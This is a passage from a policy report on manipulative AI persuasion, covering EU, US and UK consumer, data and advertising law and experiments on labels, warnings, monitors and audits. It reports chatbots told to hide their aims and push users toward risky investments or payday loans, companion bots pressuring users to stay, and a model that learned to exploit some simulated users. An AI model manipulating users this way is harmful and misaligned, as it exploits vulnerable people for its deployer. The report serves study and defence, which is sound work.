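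### What other EU law adds

Even if the AI Act does not prohibit the sleep-aid company's conduct, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers, may do so. The directive does not require significant harm. A misleading practice breaks it if the practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it deceptively. If the chatbot warns that a rival's tablet causes grogginess but omits that the company's own tablet does too, the company is probably breaking the law. The case is much weaker if the chatbot makes only true statements, includes the important facts and just sounds less enthusiastic about rival products.

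The directive also bans aggressive practices. A court can consider whether the company knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. A bereavement could qualify. But the practice is aggressive only if the company also harassed or coerced the customer, or used a position of power to pressure him. The company might have such power over the widower if he talks to its chatbot every night, but probably not if it only shows him a single advert about a quiet house.

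The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, and for health data this usually means explicit consent. In its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* judgment, the Court of Justice held that even an online order for a non-prescription medicine sold only in pharmacies can reveal health data. The sleep-aid company's sales records might therefore count as health data. Data about grief or loneliness is not sensitive under the GDPR unless it reveals something that is, such as depression. People can refuse direct marketing, and the profiling behind it, at any time. However, someone who has agreed to personalised adverts may have agreed to adverts based on data from a time when they were distressed.

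The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, even with consent. It also bans profiling-based adverts to users whom a platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. These rules apply to services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, and a shop's private sales chatbot isn't obviously one of them. The Act's ban on manipulative design also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

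A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Online political adverts can use personal data for targeting only if the person supplied the data and gave explicit consent. Advertisers can't profile people using sensitive data such as their ethnicity or political opinions, or target people more than a year below voting age. Meta and Google stopped carrying political adverts in the EU rather than apply the rules. The regulation limits how campaigns can use personal profiles, but most of a chatbot's persuasive effect doesn't depend on those profiles.

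### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and aims to protect consumers as well online as offline (European Commission, *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age*, 2026). The European Parliament and the national governments still have to take positions before the proposal can become law. The rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so they are unlikely to affect anyone before 2028.

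The proposal would ban deceptive or manipulative online interfaces for all traders, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. It would extend the limits on profiling-based adverts beyond platforms. It would also recognise that a serious misfortune can make a consumer vulnerable, which could help the widower. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this change in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but leave open whether the proposal gives enough protection when AI agents or personalised prices are involved.

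The Commission's 2025 consultation raised the problem of adverts that exploit personal problems, money troubles or negative mental states (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The impact assessment's preferred option included a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalised advertising omits it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The sleep-aid company could therefore still write to the widower about his loneliness, unless the message broke one of the proposal's general rules on unfair or manipulative practices.

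For companion apps, the proposal would require an off switch for addictive features, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. A leaked draft also covered AI that prolongs use by simulating a relationship, as Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) reported. Children would get more protection from another proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026. Companion apps open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and so would many general chatbots, according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

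### The United States

The US has no federal law against manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices.

A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. When a company aims its message at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A claim addressed to exhausted night-shift workers therefore has to be clear to them. A false claim is still deceptive if it carries a label, as Protzmann points out in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (2026).

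Under US law, a practice is *unfair* if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC's long-standing policy is that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so the €7.2 million loss that the AI Act probably wouldn't cover could meet that requirement. The FTC would also have to show that customers couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss, and the company would reply that they could have looked up the other tablets in a minute.

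Under FTC policy, emotional effects alone don't ordinarily make a practice unfair, whereas the EU's AI Act expressly covers serious psychological harm. A companion chatbot that makes its users miserable without costing them money is therefore harder for regulators to act against in the US. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first breach of its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. Such an inquiry can lead to enforcement but doesn't itself forbid anything.

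States have begun to regulate AI companions directly. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California requires these reminders for users known to be minors, and a notice for anyone else who might be misled into thinking the companion is human. Californians harmed when a company breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version of the California bill would have stopped companions from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision, and neither law forbids messages that beg an adult to keep chatting.

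US law only partly restricts the use of private chats to target adverts. Since May 2025, Utah has barred companies that run mental health chatbots from using what people type to choose or customise adverts for other products. About 20 states have general privacy laws that let people opt out of targeted advertising. Most of these laws define it as advertising based on activity on other companies' websites and apps, so they often don't cover a chatbot company that uses its own chats to choose adverts on its own service. A company that says it won't use chats this way must still keep that promise, because breaking it would be deceptive.

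### The United Kingdom

British consumer law resembles the EU directive it grew out of. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned misleading and aggressive practices, and it recognises that circumstances, as well as age or health, can make people vulnerable. That definition fits a recent widower better than the AI Act's list. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide for itself that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's Article 5, so nobody has to prove significant harm, but it also has no specific ban on manipulative AI outside commerce.

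The Advertising Standards Authority applies a separate code to adverts, including those on a company's own website. Adverts must be recognisable as adverts, must not mislead and must not cause fear or distress without a good reason. The line "Another long night in a quiet house?" might well break the last rule. The authority can have an advert withdrawn and publish its ruling, but it can't issue fines. Its code does not cover adverts meant to influence elections.

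UK data protection law is close to the GDPR, and people have the same right to refuse direct marketing.

### Five practices compared

The table shows the usual legal position for adults in December 2026, assuming the company does not lie. Individual cases can be decided differently, especially where courts have not yet applied an old rule to a chatbot.

| Practice | Evidence of harm | EU | US | UK |
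|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sales chatbot that talks down rivals | Strong effect on choices; financial loss not measured | Lawful unless misleading or significantly harmful | Lawful unless deceptive or unfair | Lawful unless misleading |
| Adverts based on private chats | Clear privacy risk; little evidence on purchases | Usually needs consent; platforms can't use sensitive data | Mostly lawful, with state exceptions | Needs a legal basis; users can refuse |
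| Adverts fitted to inferred mood or personality | Weak for personality; almost untested for mood | No general ban; data and consumer law apply | Mostly lawful | Lawful unless misleading, aggressive or needlessly distressing |
| Emotional appeals to stop a user leaving | Small delays in experiments; worse pressure in interviews | Banned if significant harm is likely; may also be aggressive | Mostly lawful | May be aggressive, but uncertain |
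| Licensed clones that address people individually | No clear harm if the claims are true | Lawful with consent and disclosure | Lawful within the licence | Lawful with consent |

The sales chatbot is the best candidate for "legal but harmful", because it has the strongest evidence of influence and a company can often run one lawfully. Evidence that buyers lose out is missing, since the book experiment promoted books at random. A real sponsor might well pay to promote a more expensive or worse product.

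Proving a breach would also be difficult because a chatbot writes something different for everyone, unlike a billboard, which a regulator can simply read. Qiu and Mei distinguish between naming a product and framing. An auditor can spot a named product in a single answer, but can detect framing only by comparing the answer with what the chatbot would have written without the sponsor. An investigator would need the company's instructions to the chatbot, a large sample of conversations and a way to run the same system without the sales pitch.

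European law already largely covers adverts based on private chats, and their legality depends mainly on consent. Where the GDPR applies, a company that uses chats about depression to target adverts without explicit consent is probably breaking the law. In most of the US, the same practice may be legal if the company's privacy policy disclosed it.

The evidence that personality-matched adverts sell more is mixed, and selling more isn't harm. Mood could matter more than personality because it can show when a person's judgement is weak. The European Commission describes as manipulation a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Article 5 of the AI Act would still apply only if the harm was significant. A company that guesses the same mood from typed words may also avoid the Act's rules on emotion recognition, which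 cover only emotions inferred from biometric data such as a face or voice.

Appeals to stay are legally uncertain because a user who stays may lose only time. However, European authorities now treat continuing to use a service as a consumer decision, and the Digital Fairness Act would write this into law, according to Sibony and colleagues. A companion chatbot that "grabs" a user's arm could therefore count as an aggressive practice even if the user pays nothing. The "one more thing" line would be much harder to forbid, though it delayed people longest.

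Licensed voice clones are the weakest example of legal but harmful AI persuasion. The performer has agreed to the cloning, and an advert in which a familiar voice names the listener's local chemist doesn't obviously hurt anyone. If the clone recommends a product the performer has never tried, ordinary advertising law applies.

### Should there be new bans?

In March 2026, European business groups urged the Commission to pause the Digital Fairness Act and focus on enforcing existing law, while consumer and digital rights groups called for new duties (Brandstätter, 2026, *New EU consumer law's scope and ambition splits industry and advocacy groups*). The business groups have a point, because the directive on unfair practices already covers many misleading chatbots, and a second ban would achieve little if regulators lack the staff to investigate breaches of the first.

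Supporters of new rules reply that existing rules leave too much to be argued case by case. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, so companies will keep producing them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, estimates that unfair online practices have recently caused at least €7.9 billion in financial harm a year. BEUC (2026) also wants the law to stop assuming an "average consumer" who is well informed and careful, since anyone can be vulnerable online. With a specific ban, regulators would not have to prove in each case that an average consumer would have been misled.

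A ban on all adverts based on chats would also stop adverts that people want. Qiu and Mei accept that people with limited time can benefit when a system finds relevant products for them. The nurse who asked how to darken a bedroom may be glad to see an advert for blackout curtains. This is a good argument against a total ban, but it does little to defend using the widower's loneliness to sell him tablets. A narrower rule could bar commercial advertisers from using signs of grief, debt or self-harm, while still allowing the curtain advert.

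The US constitution protects truthful advertising, though less strongly than political speech. A government that restricts it must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to doctors. A ban on using chat records to tailor adverts could face the same challenge. *Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech* (West, Novelli and colleagues) proposes treating the systems that recommend online content as commercial speech, which would leave more room for regulation than full free-speech protection.

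The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so it does not threaten the FTC's rules on deception. The Vermont law was also vulnerable because it singled out marketing while letting others use the same records, and the court suggested that a broader privacy law would have been easier to defend. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do.

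Companies will find it hard to tell what the law allows if it relies on vague words such as "manipulative" and "significant". Roeingh raises the same difficulty about the EU KIDS Act, asking where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company can test for harm that may emerge only over time. A vague rule can deter a small company from building a friendly AI tutor, while a large company can hire lawyers and go ahead.

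A list of forbidden acts would be clearer. The Digital Fairness Act would add a blacklist of deceptive designs, which the Commission could update without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome that power, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over how far the Commission can extend bans on its own. Companies could also evade a list by switching tactics. For example, if the law banned AI companions from claiming that they would suffer when a user left, companies could have them say "one more thing" instead.

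Tailoring usually adds little to a good generic message, so a ban would impose costs for little benefit. This is a convincing argument against a general ban on personality-matched adverts.

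## Do labels, warnings and training protect people?

Labelling a message as AI-written hardly makes it less persuasive. Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them has roughly halved its effect on their political opinions, but researchers measured this reduction in the same sitting as the warning. Warnings can also make people resist accurate information.

People may not notice a label, may not understand what it implies, or may understand it and still find the message convincing. Roughly,

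share of persuasion prevented = share who notice × share of those who understand × share of the effect they then resist

Suppose the sleep-aid company labels its chatbot's advice, and half of customers notice the label. Of those, 60% realise that the advice favours the company's tablet, which reduces the sales pitch's effect on them by 40%. The label would then reduce the pitch's overall effect by 12% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4). Even if every customer noticed the label, the reduction would be only 24%.

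### "AI-generated"

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. Support rose by 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval 1.7 lower to 2.0 higher). The AI label also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

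Almost 95% of people who got the AI label believed it, so they had noticed and understood it. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust. The messages also used evidence, which can be convincing whoever presents it.

Labels on chatbots have done no better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults. The experiment took place in the week before the EU began requiring that people be told when they are talking to an AI.

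| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, though 30% of those without a label also falsely remembered seeing one. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. That can't be the whole explanation, because labelling also made no difference in Gallegos and colleagues' study, where the label was new information to most readers. Only 31% of the people who read the unlabelled messages in that study thought an AI had written them.

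Some studies have found that labels have an effect. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. The messages corrected misinformation, so the label weakened good advice.

### "Sponsored"

The warning and "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had no clear effect on what people chose. The chatbot raised the choice of promoted books 41.2 percentage points above chance, and the best estimate is that the warning and labels reduced this by 5.7 points, or 14%.

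Qiu and Mei argue that disclosure works less well for slanted descriptions than for a product in a visible advertising slot, because people can't discount an influence they can't perceive.

Shoppers can avoid some of this influence by asking for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told 12 models that they worked for a travel site with airline sponsors, then asked them for help getting to Mumbai. Each model could offer a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one at $500 to $700 on a similar schedule. Ten freely downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and two older OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, these rates fell to 1.0% and zero.

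No real shoppers took part, and the prices made the better flight obvious. A comparison table would help less with novels, where the better choice is less obvious. With fifty products instead of two, a chatbot could also leave the best competing product out of the table.

### "Chosen for you because of your profile"

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants who were unusually high or low in openness to experience. Each person rated 15 real political adverts from Facebook, ten of which matched their level of openness. Five of the matched adverts came with a popup. In the last two studies, the popup described the advert as "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and named microtargeting as the likely reason. The table gives average persuasiveness ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

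| | Unmatched | Matched | Matched, with popup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Study 2a | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Study 2b | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The popup lowered ratings slightly in all three studies, removing about a quarter of the advantage from matching on average, but only the drop in the last study was statistically significant. The researchers consider the effect practically zero. That seems too strong, because they treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and matching itself added only about 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning could therefore remove most of the advantage and still count as negligible. The popup clearly didn't eliminate the advantage, but it may have reduced it slightly.

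The researchers suggest that some people took the popup as confirmation that the advert suited them. Participants also knew that the advert was matched to their own survey answers, and people mind that less than covert tracking. None of the studies tested a label that named the fact used to target an advert, such as "You are seeing this because you told our chatbot that you dread going to bed", and the widower might react quite differently to a label like that.

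Another approach is to teach people about their own personality before they see adverts. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* found that this helped them spot adverts aimed at them, but it didn't measure whether the adverts persuaded them any less.

### Explaining what the chatbot is trying to do

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the disclosure that halved persuasion quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. People who read them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't clearly angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. Because the disclosure contained several facts, the experiment can't show which mattered.

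A much vaguer warning may be enough to reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some people a short paragraph explaining that language models can serve purposes other than accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a model then argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Opinions moved 48% less among people who had read the warning (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), an average reduction of about 2 points out of 100. Telling people which side the model would take made no clear further difference.

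The warning to the book buyers may have had less effect because, unlike most people in the political experiments, they didn't already have a settled opinion. Researchers could test this by giving Orchinik and Rand's paragraph to people shopping for books.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. One group acted as a language model in training, predicting words, imitating good answers and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then asked each of the 274 participants to donate to charity, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended a "Featured" hotel. The chatbot's odds of success were 42% lower with people who had taken the lesson (plausible range 4% to 65%). The chatbots used participants' demographic details, so this is some evidence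 that training can help against tailored persuasion, but the study didn't test an untailored version.

### Warnings during the conversation

The largest reduction came from software that pointed out each tactic as a chatbot used it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing them towards risky investments. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then appeared under manipulative replies, and people could click a tag to see the tactic and the hidden aim. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the software and 3.3 points with it.

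The software could identify the tactics because the researchers had the chatbot write down its plan before each reply. A company trying to manipulate people would be unlikely to provide such a plan. When the researchers asked another model to spot the tactics from the conversation alone, its answers barely matched the researchers' own, and two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other.

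*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that had no access to the chatbot's plan. It looked for five broad patterns, including flattery and favouring a brand, while 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the monitor and 53.7% when it warned them at the moment of manipulation. When they had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not clearly better than having no monitor. Briefing people in advance had no clear benefit either, but each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a benefit.

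Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative reply themselves. Flattery was the hardest pattern to notice, and people followed advice most often when it came with flattery. The warnings seem to have made people more cautious without making them better at recognising manipulation.

### Does protection last, and what does it cost?

None of these experiments tested people again days or weeks later. The effect of a persuasive conversation can partly last for a month, so someone might stay persuaded after forgetting the warning. Warnings also become less effective with repetition. People who see the same paragraph every time they open a chatbot will probably stop reading it.

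It is also unclear how often warnings make people reject accurate information. Orchinik and Rand found no clear fall in general trust in AI, and in Fan and colleagues' study, trust fell by similar amounts after the lesson and the history video. But both findings concern general trust in AI, which is different from believing a particular accurate message.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether warning people about political bias in ChatGPT makes it less persuasive. They had ChatGPT talk truthfully with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning made the conversation 28% less persuasive, and the share of people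 who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning also slightly lowered participants' trust in chatbots.

That warning appealed to party loyalty, so a neutral one might do less damage. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments in which teaching people misinformation tricks helped them judge content without making them distrust everything. Those experiments mostly used fixed material such as news posts. To test warnings about chatbots, researchers should show the same warning before an honest conversation and a manipulative one, and see whether people resist only the manipulative one.

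### Protection that doesn't depend on the user

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Keep promotion out of recommendations | Tested on shoppers in one large experiment |
| Limit the personal data a system can use | Partly tested, by comparing messages and adverts with and without it |
| Ban certain tactics | Tested only indirectly, by changing chatbots' instructions |
| Have outsiders audit companies' instructions | Proposed; researchers have tested models using instructions they wrote themselves |
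| Test models for manipulation before release | Tests exist, but no known study shows that they reduce harm |

In the book experiment, the warning and labels removed 14% of the persuasive chatbot's influence. Describing every book neutrally removed about 83%, even though sponsored books still came first.

**Data limits.** Removing a political chatbot's profile of the user would reduce its persuasive effect by less than half a point, so privacy is a better reason for data limits than their effect on opinions. Limits may matter more in advertising, where clicks fell sharply when researchers replaced targeted adverts with untargeted ones. But advertisers can get round a ban on sensitive data by using proxies, which are harmless-looking facts that correlate with the forbidden one. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes real political adverts that reached ethnic groups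 this way. If the law stopped the sleep-aid company from using data on bereavement, the company could look for customers whose grocery orders had recently halved.

**Tactics.** DeepMind's model changed political opinions about as often without instructions to manipulate as with them, so banning manipulative tactics might leave much of the influence in place. The book experiment gives some indirect support for rules against one-sided product descriptions, since people chose fewer sponsored books when the chatbots described the books more evenly.

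A company could misreport what it has told its chatbot to do, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of intent to be binding and open to audit. Auditors might not have to catch every subtle attempt at persuasion, at least in politics, because Velez and colleagues found that such attempts had little effect.

Tests by Maier and colleagues show what an auditor could learn from a company's instructions to its AI model. When models were told to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 conversations with users who described money troubles, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. Asking for a comparison table wouldn't help users much if every option in it was a bad loan.

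The tests also show how an audit can go wrong. In an early run, the model judging the flight recommendations ran out of space before giving its verdict. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when earlier research implied about 65%, and an auditor who trusted the lower figure would have cleared the models.

**Testing before release.** Google DeepMind's experiments are one way to test a model for manipulation. Another is OpenAI's MakeMePay, which measures whether a model can persuade its conversation partner to hand over money. Fan and colleagues adapted it for their study. Such tests can miss a model that harms only some users, as they did with the one that learned to exploit 2% of its simulated users. The shop that deploys a model can also give it a sales script after it passes, so testers need to try the model with such scripts too.
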